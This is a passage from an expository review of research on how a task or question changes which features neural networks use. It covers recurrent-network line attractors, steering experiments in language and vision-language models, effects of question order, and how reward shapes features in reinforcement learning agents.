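The axes that the researchers estimated separately for the two tasks largely agreed. This counted against another possible explanation for the selection, that the motion axis lined up with the choice axis only while the monkey was judging motion. The researchers still had to explain how the same input could push the same decision in one task and not in the other.

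### The line attractor and the selection vector

To find a possible mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network. It received separate noisy signals for motion and colour, plus two inputs that indicated the task, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial. Training specified the correct answers but not how to compute them. The trained network's population activity had most of the features seen in the monkeys, and the researchers could inspect all of its connections.

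Without sensory input, this network has many fixed points, which are states that don't change over time. They lie close together along a line, with one choice at each end. The line is an approximate *line attractor*, meaning that changes in the network's state along the line persist, while changes in other directions fade as the state returns to the line. The position on the line can therefore store the evidence gathered so far. Each task has its own line, in a different part of the state space.

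A pulse of motion knocks the state off the line. Where it comes back depends on the recurrent connections, and near a fixed point, where the dynamics are roughly linear, the net movement along the line is

movement = s · i

Here i is the displacement that the pulse causes, and s is the *selection vector*, which the recurrent connections determine. (In the linearised system, the line attractor runs along the right eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and s is the matching left eigenvector.)

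A small example shows how an input can enter the network and still leave the decision alone. Let the state have three coordinates, for choice, motion and colour, with the line attractor along the choice coordinate. Suppose that a motion pulse displaces the state by (1, 2, 0) and a colour pulse displaces it by (1, 0, 2). Both pulses immediately push the state one unit towards a choice. When the task is to judge motion, let the selection vector be (1, 0.5, −0.5). Then

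motion pulse: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 2

colour pulse: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 0

As the colour activity dies away, the recurrent connections move the state back by the one unit it had gained, whereas they move the state forward by another unit as the motion activity dies away. If the selection vector becomes (1, −0.5, 0.5) when the task is to judge colour, the two results swap, although the pulses are the same. Someone who measured the network only in the first instant after a pulse would see no selection.

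In the trained network, short pulses of motion moved the state a similar distance along the line under either task. The relaxation afterwards undid this movement when motion was irrelevant and enlarged it when motion was relevant.

The recurrent connections can do different things with fixed weights because the inputs that indicate the task shift the whole network into another region of its state space. In that region, different units are on the steep and flat parts of their response curves. A unit on a flat part passes on almost none of the changes in its input, so the effective connections change. The tiny network for the two blocks worked the same way.

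Later work found the same arrangement and showed that it needs little structure. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a network of 128 units to add up one of two noisy streams, alongside a second system that approximated the network by switching between linear systems. They found two line attractors, each with a selection vector that was strongly aligned with the relevant input and nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. The layout was much the same when they trained the network without the second system. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, built networks by hand from random connections plus a structured part. A structured part of rank two (the sum of two matrices, each formed from one pair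 of vectors) was enough for tasks of this kind.

### Networks with and without a gate

Mante and colleagues built their network to receive both sensory signals at full strength under both tasks, so it could not use an upstream filter. A network with such a filter, or gate, could do the task equally well. In the three-coordinate example, the selection vector would stay at (1, 0.5, 0.5) for both tasks, and a gate set by the task would multiply the irrelevant pulse by zero before it arrived. The table shows what happens to a motion pulse in each design.

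| Motion pulse | Ungated network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement when judging motion | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Final movement of the decision when judging motion | 2 | 2 |
| Displacement when judging colour | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Final movement of the decision when judging colour | 0 | 0 |
| Final movement if the task switches from colour to motion just after the pulse | 2 | 0 |

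Behaviour under a constant task can't distinguish the two designs, but a probe could, because the irrelevant motion remains decodable in the ungated network until it fades. The last row assumes that the switch itself doesn't move the state. In that case, if the task changes soon enough, the ungated network can still use evidence that arrived before the change, whereas the gated network has lost it.

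Mante and colleagues' trained network retained the feature it wasn't using. The irrelevant signal kept deflecting the network's state for as long as the input was on. In the monkeys, the deflections faded before the dots disappeared, and Mante and colleagues suggest that the sensory input weakens once the animal has decided. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) also report that the prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

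It is not very surprising that a network trained on both tasks retains colour information when the task doesn't require it. The network needs a pathway for colour in half of its trials, and because error is measured only at the output, training does not penalise colour activity that has no effect there. However, the early-fusion networks of Walsman and colleagues seemed to lose much of the information that the request made irrelevant.

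### Which mechanism do brains and trained networks use?

Gating the input and changing the dynamics are two ends of a range. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues, including Mante and Sussillo, worked out what lies between them. They trained rats on an auditory version of the task. Each trial contained a rapid train of clicks that varied in pitch (high or low) and side (left or right). Depending on the cue, the rat had to report which side or which pitch had been more common. As in the monkeys, irrelevant information still reached the frontal cortex.

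For a feature to count more when it is relevant, s · i must be larger under that task than under the other. Write Δ for the difference between the two tasks and a bar for the average over them. Then

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues split the first term into two parts. The part of Δi parallel to the line attractor affects the decision at once, while the perpendicular part affects it only as the state relaxes. In the ungated network of the example, Δi is zero for a motion pulse, and Δs = (0, 1, −1) accounts for the whole difference of 2. In the gated network, Δs is zero, and the parallel and perpendicular parts of Δi contribute 1 each. A network can solve the task with any mixture of these three components if their total is large enough.

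When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random starting weights, the solutions clustered near the end where only the selection vector changes. This result supports the 2013 paper's claim about trained networks and comes from a better method, since the earlier linearisation could not have revealed a change in such a network's input even if one had occurred.

The claim that the prefrontal cortex works like the trained network has weaker support. Pagan and colleagues also designed networks across the whole range of mixtures, including some in which the selection vector doesn't change, and all of them produced population plots that looked like those from the rats and monkeys. These plots had been the main evidence for the claim, but they are compatible with every mixture. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*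 likewise reports that the classical analysis of neural dynamics cannot distinguish the main candidate mechanisms.

Timing helps distinguish the mechanisms. A parallel change in the input makes relevant and irrelevant clicks differ immediately in their effect on the choice axis, whereas with the other two mechanisms the difference grows gradually. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 putative neurons in seven rats and found that the rats varied widely. Even within one rat, the result for pitch did not predict the result for location.

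They then checked this against behaviour. If the difference takes time to develop, a click just before the decision should have nearly the same effect whether or not it is relevant, and the gap should be larger for earlier clicks. The neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73 across the seven rats and two features. The researchers had predicted a negative correlation because one measure runs forward from the click and the other runs backward from the decision. They took the two measures from different halves of the sound, so the agreement doesn't come from counting the same clicks twice.

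The selection vector is still unconfirmed in any animal, because the recordings could not distinguish a change in it from a perpendicular change in the input. Both act gradually. Researchers also dispute whether brains filter out irrelevant input early, and there are published experiments on both sides. A weaker signal when the input is irrelevant would not settle the question, because the effect on the decision depends on s · i and not on the length of i. In the ungated example, a motion pulse of length 2.2 has no lasting effect when the task is colour, while a pulse of length 0.5 along the line would move the decision by 0.5.

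### The same facts and a different question

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, extended the design to transformers and related hybrid models. Each prompt describes three points with invented names such as Pibepaka and Kupepezi, which we can call A, B and C. It states whether each of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C is present or absent, and ends with a question. In one task, the model must say whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path from A through B to C. In the other, it must say whether the direct arrow A→C is present. If the path exists but the direct arrow doesn't, the same facts require "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

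These models process text from left to right, and the facts come before the question, so the hidden states of the fact tokens are identical under both tasks. Only late selection is therefore possible. The ungated recurrent network behaves similarly, but here the order of the prompt guarantees that the facts are retained.

Mohapatra and Bassett studied attention heads, the attention operations that run side by side in a transformer layer, each with its own weights. The heads add their results to the token's running hidden state, called the residual stream. In each of five models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Mohapatra and Bassett measured three heads (H1 to H3, in order of depth) and one later point in the residual stream, all at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

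The *influence* of a head i on a later site j is the response at j to a push at i. For each site the researchers fixed a direction along which its activity differs between the tasks. They pushed the head's output along its direction by two standard deviations, forwards in one run and backwards in another, and recorded the positions zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ of the later site along its own direction, also in standard deviations:

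Iᵢⱼ = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 4

Everything in between runs as usual, so the effect can travel by any route. The *importance* of a site is how much the answer depends on it:

Pᵢ = m − mᵢ

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and mᵢ is the same difference after the researchers replace the activity at site i with its average.

Influence changed with the task. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the influence of H1 on H2 was −0.0145 for the path question and 0.00101 for the direct-arrow question. H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and its influence on the residual point fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. These effects are small, and even in the largest, a push of one standard deviation moves the later site by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The two questions also differ in length and wording, and the path question names two arrows where the other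 names one. Part of the change may come from the wording, and paraphrasing one question would show how large that part is.

Mohapatra and Bassett also claim that the pattern of influence changes more than the pattern of importance. They treat the six influences as one vector and the four importances as another, and measure how far each turns between tasks. The influences turned further than the importances by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 in Qwen3-14B, and less than one in Falcon-H1-7B. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the residual point accounts for at least 97.8 percent of the squared length of the importance vector, and a vector with one dominant entry hardly turns when that entry changes. In Gemma, the residual point's importance fell from 8.04 to 3.31 logits between the tasks, yet the vector turned by only about 4 degrees. Without the residual point, the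 influences turned less than the importances in two of the four models, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

### Editing a fact inside the network

The evidence that the question determines which fact affects the answer is much stronger. Mohapatra and Bassett took the difference between the hidden states for "present" and "absent" and added it to the tokens of one fact, which in effect changes the fact without changing the text. When they made the same edit under both questions, its effect on the answer was larger when the fact was relevant, by 13 to 17 logits in Gemma and 36 to 52 in Qwen, after subtracting the effect of scrambled edits of the same size. Any model that answers both questions correctly must show this kind of goal-by-feature interaction, so the more interesting result is where the effect travels.

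To trace the selective effect, they left the edited fact in place and restored a later layer's activity to its unedited values at the tokens between the end of the question and the end of the prompt. For the arrow A→B, this removed 35.2 of the 36.5 logits in Qwen, after allowing for the effect of scrambled restorations, and 6.9 of 13.1 in Gemma. So by that depth, the tokens after the question carry nearly all of the selective effect in Qwen but only about half in Gemma. The restored layer is near the end of Qwen but only a little past the middle of Gemma, which may explain some of the difference.

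### Switching the task while the instruction stays the same

In their main experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett used two simpler tasks, reporting whether fact 1 is present and reporting whether fact 2 is present. The two prompts differ in one digit. The researchers averaged the hidden states under each instruction, took the difference, and added it to the hidden states in a run with the instruction to read fact 1. They made this edit a little under a third of the way through the network, at the token with the digit and all later tokens, but not at the tokens of the facts.

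The researchers computed the steering vector only from prompts on which both instructions require the same answer, then tested it on those and on prompts where the required answers differ. In both Gemma and Qwen, steering with it switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the required answers differed and left the correct answer in place on all 512 where they agreed. Random edits of the same size changed no answers. A vector that merely biased the model towards "true" or "false" could not produce this pattern, so this one seems to encode the task.

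The heads then responded to the other fact. Before the edit, changing fact 1 altered the output of Gemma's H3 by 16.4 (a mean squared distance), and changing fact 2 altered it by 0.2. After the edit, changing fact 1 altered it by 0.1 and changing fact 2 by 16.7. H2 switched in a similar way, though less completely, as did both heads in Qwen. The influences between the selected sites also moved most of the way to the pattern that the other written instruction produces, and their squared distance from it fell by 93.2 percent in Gemma and 76.7 percent in Qwen.

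The way Mohapatra and Bassett chose these heads limits what this result reveals about them. They ranked heads by how well their activity separates prompts whose answer is "true" from prompts whose answer is "false", then kept a set whose removal makes the model's answers worse. A head that carries the answer will respond to whichever fact the answer depends on, so these heads should switch once the edit has switched the answer. A further analysis avoids this problem by including every head, 672 in Gemma and 1,600 in Qwen. The typical head shifted towards the newly relevant fact, and the shift grew with depth. This fits a gradual spread of the selected fact through the later layers, but it doesn't identify which heads select that fact.

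H2 and H3 are probably not the main heads behind the switch. Restoring either head to its unedited output while leaving the edit in place moved the answer back by 0.6 to 1.6 percent of the shift the edit had caused. Most of the switch must run through other components, or through so many at once that no single head has much effect.

### Does the task change how one head affects another?

A head might respond to a new fact and still pass its output on in the same way as before. To test whether the passing on changes too, Mohapatra and Bassett built a *response map*, a matrix that predicts the change in H3 from a change in H2. They pushed H2 back and forth along two directions and recorded the resulting changes, aₖ in H2 and bₖ in H3. The map is

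M = ½ Σₖ bₖaₖᵀ / ‖aₖ‖²

The researchers made two maps for every prompt, one with the task edit and one without. They replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different, and used the maps to predict the effect on H3. In Gemma, the map for the current condition had a mean squared error 53.6 percent lower than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, its error was 5.0 percent lower.

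The Gemma result is good evidence that the later head's response to the earlier one depends on the task. It is the closest thing in this experiment to a changed selection vector, since an equal displacement has a different effect downstream. The Qwen result is weak. Either its two maps are nearly the same, or neither captures much of what H3 does. The baseline is also easy to beat, because half of the averaged map comes from the wrong condition. Mohapatra and Bassett acknowledge that, because the maps come from the same prompt as the test, the improvement doesn't show that anyone could predict the response to a new prompt.

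The prompts are small, with three facts and a one-token answer. Changing "fact 1" to "fact 2" is also a modest change of goal, closer to looking up another entry in a list than to taking on a different kind of task. Mohapatra and Bassett applied their internal edit only to this pair and not to the path and direct-arrow questions, which require different operations on the facts.

### How a language model carries its task

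The edit's success means that, partway through these two models, one fixed displacement can represent the difference between the tasks for any combination of facts. Mohapatra and Bassett cite supporting work by Todd and colleagues (2024), who found that a few heads can carry a compact representation of a task the model has learned from examples in its prompt. Inserting this representation can make the model perform the task on new inputs. They also cite Cho and colleagues (2026) on heads that suppress information irrelevant to the task. If that is right, a language model may keep every fact at the fact's own tokens and still remove the irrelevant ones from the hidden states that lead to the answer, which would combine the ungated and gated designs in one network.

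The position of the task in the prompt should also matter. Many applications state the task in a system prompt, which the developer places before the user's text. The facts then follow the task, so the model can recode them. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the system message constant and put the question after the facts, so their results can't show whether models do this. A test could put the question first and compare the hidden states of the facts under the two tasks, with a reworded version of the same question as the baseline.

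## Does a question change how a vision-language model encodes an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the models discussed here, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes these together with the text tokens. The vision encoder never receives the question, so the question can only change how the image is represented inside the language model.

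### Order decides whether the image tokens can change

Because of the causal mask, a question can change the image tokens only if it comes before the image. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured this change in Qwen3-VL-8B, using one picture of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat. They compared each image token's hidden states when the question was "What sport is on TV?" with those when it was "What is the cat doing?", using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the image first, the similarity was 1.000 at every layer, as the mask requires. With the question first, it fell with depth to 0.825 at the final layer.

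The lower figure shows that the question affects the image tokens, but it doesn't establish recoding, because a constant shift would also lower the similarity. Other text affects the tokens too. Over a larger set of pictures, the average similarity to the image shown alone was 0.91 when only a general system prompt came before the image, and 0.86 when both the system prompt and a question did.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports that the content of the text does affect how the model encodes an image. The researchers took the values that attention reads from the image tokens of LLaVA-OneVision 7B and used them for visual tasks, without asking the model for an answer. One task was to label the parts of motorway scenes at night. Putting a sentence with the correct place and time of day before the image raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2.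 The score was 63.2 with an irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea, and 62.1 with a sentence that gave the wrong place and time. The gains on three other tests were below one point. The sentences about place and time gave the model information about the picture, whereas a goal tells it what to find out.

### A mark on the relevant object

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on goals. The researchers gave two models, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, a question followed by an image. Most of the images were synthetic scenes of two or three objects, drawn from six colours and six shapes, with none repeated in a scene. Each object covered a four-by-four block of image tokens, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to it.

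The model had three tasks. In the counting task, it had to say how many shapes were, for example, red. In the yes/no task, it had to say whether the image contained a particular shape, such as a circle. In the spatial task, it had to name the shape above, below, left or right of a landmark such as a green square. An object was a *referent* if the question picked it out.

Song and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a question referred to an object, using only that object's image tokens. In early layers, the probes were at chance, about 50%. Their accuracy then rose and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the researchers replaced the question with an empty string, a description of every object in the scene, or a description of three absent objects, the probes stayed at chance in every layer.

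Those controls rule out a bias in the scenes, such as referents tending to appear in one part of the picture. For counting and the yes/no task, they leave open a simpler explanation, that the word "red" affects the tokens of red objects whether or not those objects are the goal. The spatial task rules this out because a question like "What shapes are above the green square?" names only the landmark, and the probe has to separate two other objects. To succeed, it needs information in an object's tokens about whether that object has the requested relation to the landmark.

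### Moving the mark changes the answer

To test whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues built steering vectors. They ran the same image with two questions that picked out different objects, took the difference between an object's hidden states when the question referred to it and when it didn't, and averaged these differences over many images. They then added the vector to an object's tokens, or subtracted it from them, across a block of 15 layers. They tested this on 1,000 examples per task that the model had answered correctly.

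In one scene with a single green shape, they added the vector to a blue cross and asked how many green shapes there were. Qwen answered "2". In the spatial task, they subtracted the vector from the correct object and added it to the other one, which should make the model name the other object. The interventions produced the intended answer about 60 percent of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse.

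Steering can turn "yes" into "no" by damaging the tokens of the only circle, without transferring any information about relevance. Strong random vectors sometimes did this, so Song and colleagues kept the steering strength below the level at which random vectors began to have this effect. Changing "no" to "yes", or one named object to another, is better evidence of transfer because random damage is unlikely to produce the specific answer required.

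A vector from one task usually worked in the others, although the spatial vector did not work for counting. Vectors from the synthetic scenes also worked on 100 uncluttered photographs. In one photograph, when the model was asked to name the objects to the left of a bottle, moving the mark made it name a wine glass to its right. The mark therefore seems largely independent of the object's appearance and of the task.

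The researchers built Qwen's vectors for counting and the yes/no task partly from pairs of questions such as "How many circle shapes?" and "How many not circle shapes?". Both questions contain the word "circle", but the circle is relevant in only one, so any effect of the word alone would cancel out. Including such pairs made the vectors work poorly in InternVL3, so the researchers left the pairs out for that model. InternVL3's vectors for these two tasks may therefore partly reflect which words the question mentions.

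These results meet most of the conditions for a causal claim about recoding. The same question affects the encoding of two objects in the same scene differently, and moving that difference to new scenes changes the answer as expected. The main reservation is that Song and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on a validation set, so the experiment shows what the difference can do at a strength that may be greater than normal.

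### Amplifying the shape or the colour

A question could mark an object as relevant without changing the rest of the object's representation. Song and colleagues also tested whether the question changes how strongly the tokens represent the object's shape and colour. They projected the tokens onto concept directions, one for each attribute a, such as "square" or "red". Each direction was μₐ − μ, where μₐ is the average hidden state of objects with the attribute and μ is the average over all objects, both computed from images without any text.

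The researchers compared the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" with the same instruction for colour and with a plain description of the scene. The shape instruction mainly raised projections onto each object's own shape direction. The colour instruction did the same for colour, but the effect was smaller.

This comparison controls for a constant shift. If all six shapes are equally common, the six differences μₐ − μ add up to zero. The same shift added to every object would then raise the projection for some shapes and lower it for others, and these changes would roughly cancel over many objects. So if the projection onto each object's *own* shape rises on average, the instruction interacts with what is in the picture.

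The same arithmetic also weakens the paper's conclusion that the shape instruction actively suppresses shapes absent from the scene. Song and colleagues infer this from a fall in the projections onto those shapes. But if the six differences have equal length, a rise of 5 in the projection onto "square" means that the projections onto the other five shapes must fall by 1 on average, even without a separate process of suppression.

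In two further experiments, the instruction selected an object without mentioning its colour or shape. When Qwen had to describe either the front or the back one of two overlapping shapes, the image tokens represented that shape's attributes more strongly. In the spatial task, the representation of the referent's colour and shape became stronger in late layers, several layers after a probe could first identify the referent. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the model first finds the relevant object and then sharpens its representation of that object's attributes.

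They also checked the result without using the attribute directions. They showed the model 36 images, each with one object, for every combination of colour and shape, and measured how similar the object's hidden states were between images. Compared with the shape question, the colour question weakened the grouping by shape and strengthened the grouping by colour, but shape still explained the pattern of similarities better than colour did under both questions.

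### Does the amplification affect the answer?

Song and colleagues tested this by holding the hidden states of the referent's tokens fixed from a chosen layer onwards, while the rest of the network ran as usual. They measured the logit of the referent's colour minus the logit of the other object's colour, and did the same for shape. Freezing the tokens reduced this gap at every layer they tried, including the last few, and they conclude that the amplification influences the final answer.

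However, freezing those tokens stops all further processing of them, including the amplification, any strengthening of the relevance mark, and any change of format that later layers require. The reduced gap therefore shows that some later processing of the referent supports the answer, but not that the amplification does.

In a complementary experiment, Song and colleagues added colour and shape directions to the tokens of either the referent or the other object, at strengths from −120 to 120. Adding the referent's own attribute to its tokens widened the gap between the logits, and subtracting it narrowed the gap. The same range of strengths had a much smaller effect when applied to the other object's tokens, and this difference between the two objects was largest in late layers.

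So the answer depends on how strongly the referent's tokens represent its attributes. But this would also be true of a network with pure late selection, where the question leaves every object's colour unchanged and only determines which object the answer is read from. Adding "red" to that object would still affect the answer, while adding it to the other would not. The causal evidence is therefore considerably better for the relevance mark than for the amplification. A more decisive test of amplification would remove only the colour signal that the question adds, leave the rest of the tokens unchanged, and measure how far the gap shrinks.

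### One object or the whole picture?

Abhinandan and colleagues reached a different result with their picture of the television and the cat. For each question, they mapped how much the hidden state at every image patch differed from its value when the model was given the image alone. The two maps were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Between 92 and 96 percent of the change was common to both questions, and the rest was spread over the image rather than concentrated on the object being asked about.

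Abhinandan and colleagues suggest that differences between the models could matter. Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into the language model at several depths, which might blur a local change. But the measures also differ, and that alone could produce the disagreement. Suppose a question adds a vector of length 10 to every patch, and the cat's patches also get a vector of length 1, at right angles to the first, that marks them as relevant. The total change is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 on the cat and 10 elsewhere, so a map of the size of the change would look uniform. A probe trained on many scenes could still find the mark easily, because it learns the mark's direction.

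Abhinandan and colleagues removed what the two questions have in common, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. Each question may also leave its own trace on every patch, such as a trace of its topic, which could hide a smaller mark in the same way.

The logit lens, another measurement on the same picture, does pick out the objects. It converts a hidden state in the middle of the network into probabilities for words, as if it were the final one. The probability of words about cats was 8.6 times as concentrated inside the cat's region as outside it. This localisation isn't evidence that the question changed the encoding, since a cat's patches should decode to "cat" whatever the question is. When the question came before the image, the probabilities on the two objects did change with the question, but the direction of the change was unstable, so the result doesn't show that asking about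 the cat strengthened the encoding of the cat.

The choice of measure seems the more likely explanation, because Song and colleagues found an object-specific effect in two models over thousands of scenes, while the diffuse result comes from a single picture. Abhinandan and colleagues call that result only suggestive. Training the same referent probe on Qwen3-VL would show whether that model is an exception.

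### How long does the model need the image tokens?

The late amplification is also surprising because Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, found that the overall geometry of image tokens settles early in several families of VLMs, while text tokens keep changing. When they replaced the image tokens at a late layer with those from an earlier one, the captions kept almost the same meaning. When they did this with text tokens, the captions changed more the further apart the layers were.

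This need not conflict with Song and colleagues' results. In the usual image-first order, the question can't affect the image tokens, so their stability in that order isn't evidence of what happens when the question comes first. The measures also differ in sensitivity, since a late change in the image tokens might shift a logit gap without altering the meaning of a caption.

Image tokens that have stopped changing can still be necessary. When Ghosh and colleagues removed them after a chosen layer, models could still give one-token answers even if the removal was fairly early, but their captions got much worse. With early removal, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did worse than models that answered immediately, presumably because they needed to use the image repeatedly while reasoning.

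In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) traced when the model consults the image, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They placed the image before the question and blocked either the question's tokens or the answer's tokens from attending to it. When the model answered counting questions directly, accuracy fell if the question's tokens were blocked, but not if only the answer's tokens were. The question's tokens have apparently collected the information the answer needs by the time it begins. This is late selection, as in Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment.

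When the model reasoned step by step, its answer depended on the image until it had written down the facts the question required. In one test, the model had to count the objects of a given colour in one quadrant of a scene. Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored image states with those of a recoloured scene. If they did this before the model had written down the relevant colours, its answers shifted towards the count in the recoloured scene, but doing it afterwards had no clear effect.

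Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer in two conditions and then cut off its access to the image. Accuracy fell by 6 points when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and by 14 points when they had not. Since the text was the same in both conditions, the model still benefited from information it had taken from the image while processing the question.

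### Putting the question first usually lowers accuracy

Most vision-language models tested so far answer less accurately when the question comes before the image, although knowing the question in advance might be expected to help them encode the image better. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two orders in three models on three benchmarks and found that putting the question first lowered accuracy by about 6 to 26 percentage points. The largest drop was for InternVL2-8B on the benchmark MMStar, from 61.6 to 35.5 percent, compared with the 29.2 percent it scored with no image.

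Abhinandan and colleagues found the same pattern in four of five models. The table gives their results on NaturalBench, where a model gets credit for a group only if it correctly answers two questions about each of two images.

| Groups fully correct (%) | Question first | Question last | Question before and after the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 |
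| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

LLaVA's result is zero because it answers "Yes" to every question. Gemma, the exception, is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image tokens can all attend to each other, so either property might protect it.

Abhinandan and colleagues argue that when the question comes before the image, the model encodes the image well enough but fails to use the question, which is hundreds or thousands of image tokens back. They tested this in Qwen3-VL by blocking the last prompt token, where the answer begins, from attending to either the question or the image. With the question last, blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking attention to the question had no effect,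 while blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Information about the question can still reach the answer through other tokens, but the last token's direct attention to the question helps only when the question is near.

Gupta and Gandelsman locate the failure in the middle of the network. Patching the final token's hidden state from an image-first run into a question-first run repaired few answers before layer 17 and many from about layers 18 to 20. This may show only when the image-first run has computed its answer, since the patched state contains that answer from then on. They also found that in a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering, the gap shrank from 19.0 points to 7.2 on MMStar, but only from 6.1 to 5.0 on a benchmark of real-world scenes.

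Repeating the question after the image helps separate the effect of recoding from the effect of distance. The image tokens in the last column of the table are identical to those in the question-first column, because the mask keeps them from attending to the second copy of the question. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, the second copy restores the lost accuracy, so the altered image tokens can't have been the main cause of the loss. In Qwen2.5-VL, where Song and colleagues found clear recoding, it restores only about half. The altered tokens or the unfamiliar format may explain the remaining loss.

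Training probably plays a part, since the developers of most of these models recommend putting the image first. Showing Qwen3-VL the image and question twice raised its score to 37.4 percent when the image came first each time, compared with 35.4 percent when the question did.

Placing the question before the image could also improve how the model encodes the image, but this benefit may normally be hidden because the question is then farther from the answer. On Winoground, a harder test of matching captions to pictures, Qwen3-VL got 37.5 percent of groups right with the question on both sides of the image and 31.8 percent with it only at the end. The extra copy may help because it changes the image tokens or because the question appears twice. Putting both copies after the image would distinguish these explanations, since the image tokens would not change.

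## Do reinforcement learning agents use different features when their reward or goal changes?

Most reinforcement learning agents have no goal input, so their goal comes entirely from the reward in training. We therefore start with how reward affects an agent's features as it learns.

### How reward selects features

Training by reward nudges each weight in the direction that raises expected reward. A feature gains influence if relying on it earns more reward in the training scenes, for whatever reason.

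Take the robot with the two blocks again, this time with no goal input and a reward for reaching the red block. Suppose that during training a lamp always shines on the red block's side. Let r be +1 if the red block is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, let s give the side of the lamp in the same way, and let the logit for reaching left be z = ar + cs. Since s equals r in every training scene, the probability of a correct reach is

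p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + c)))

and its slope is p(1 − p) for both weights. If a and c start at 0, they therefore grow in step. When both have reached 2, the robot is right 98 percent of the time. If someone then moves the lamp to the other side, z is 0 and the robot picks at random. The reward could not favour the block over the lamp, because the two were never apart.

A more conspicuous feature gains more influence over the robot's choice. Suppose the network registers the lamp at twice the strength, so that z = ar + c(2s). Then c grows twice as fast as a, and each unit of c has twice the effect, so the lamp's influence grows four times as fast as the block's. When the two influences total 4, the lamp contributes 3.2 and the block 0.8. If the lamp is then on the wrong side, this robot reaches for it 92 percent of the time.

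That robot shows *goal misgeneralisation*. Outside its training conditions, it still acts competently but pursues a goal its designer did not intend, one that happened to earn reward in training. A robot that misses both blocks in unfamiliar light has instead lost a skill.

An agent's network can also use features that don't help it choose actions. Many agents learn to predict future reward as well as to choose actions, often with shared layers. Mott and colleagues compared Atari agents that receive the picture only through attention with an ordinary agent. They also blurred parts of a Ms Pacman frame and measured the effect on each output. In the ordinary agent, the choice of action depended mostly on the area around the player, while the prediction of reward depended mostly on the displayed score. The score presumably helps the agent estimate how much reward is still to come, although it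 doesn't help the agent decide where to turn.

### Attention under a single reward

In Mott and colleagues' agent, the attention queries come from its memory of the game so far, not the current frame. To test whether this matters, they trained two variants. One used the same learned queries at every step, and the other had no queries and weighted each place by the strength of its own features. On a scale where a human scores 100, the median over seven games was 541 with the original queries and about 275 with either variant. The original agent did better in six games and worse in Seaquest, where the enemies follow a very regular pattern.

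So an agent can benefit from letting earlier events determine what it attends to. But the reward in each game stayed the same, so these results show how attention changes with circumstances, not with goals. Mott and colleagues also trained one agent on all the games together, but the images differ between games as well as the reward.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked attention during training. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of frames and used a method that divides a network's output score among the neurons of each layer, working backward to the input pixels. They then added up the scores of each object's pixels and averaged over the frames to get that object's share of the total. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the shares must have come from the network.

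Early in training on Breakout, agents using four different algorithms all shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. This shift came before they played noticeably better. Later, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, focused about 60 percent of their attention on the bricks. The share was about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

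Atrey and colleagues' tests showed that saliency maps can mislead, so Beylier and colleagues also changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Altering the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

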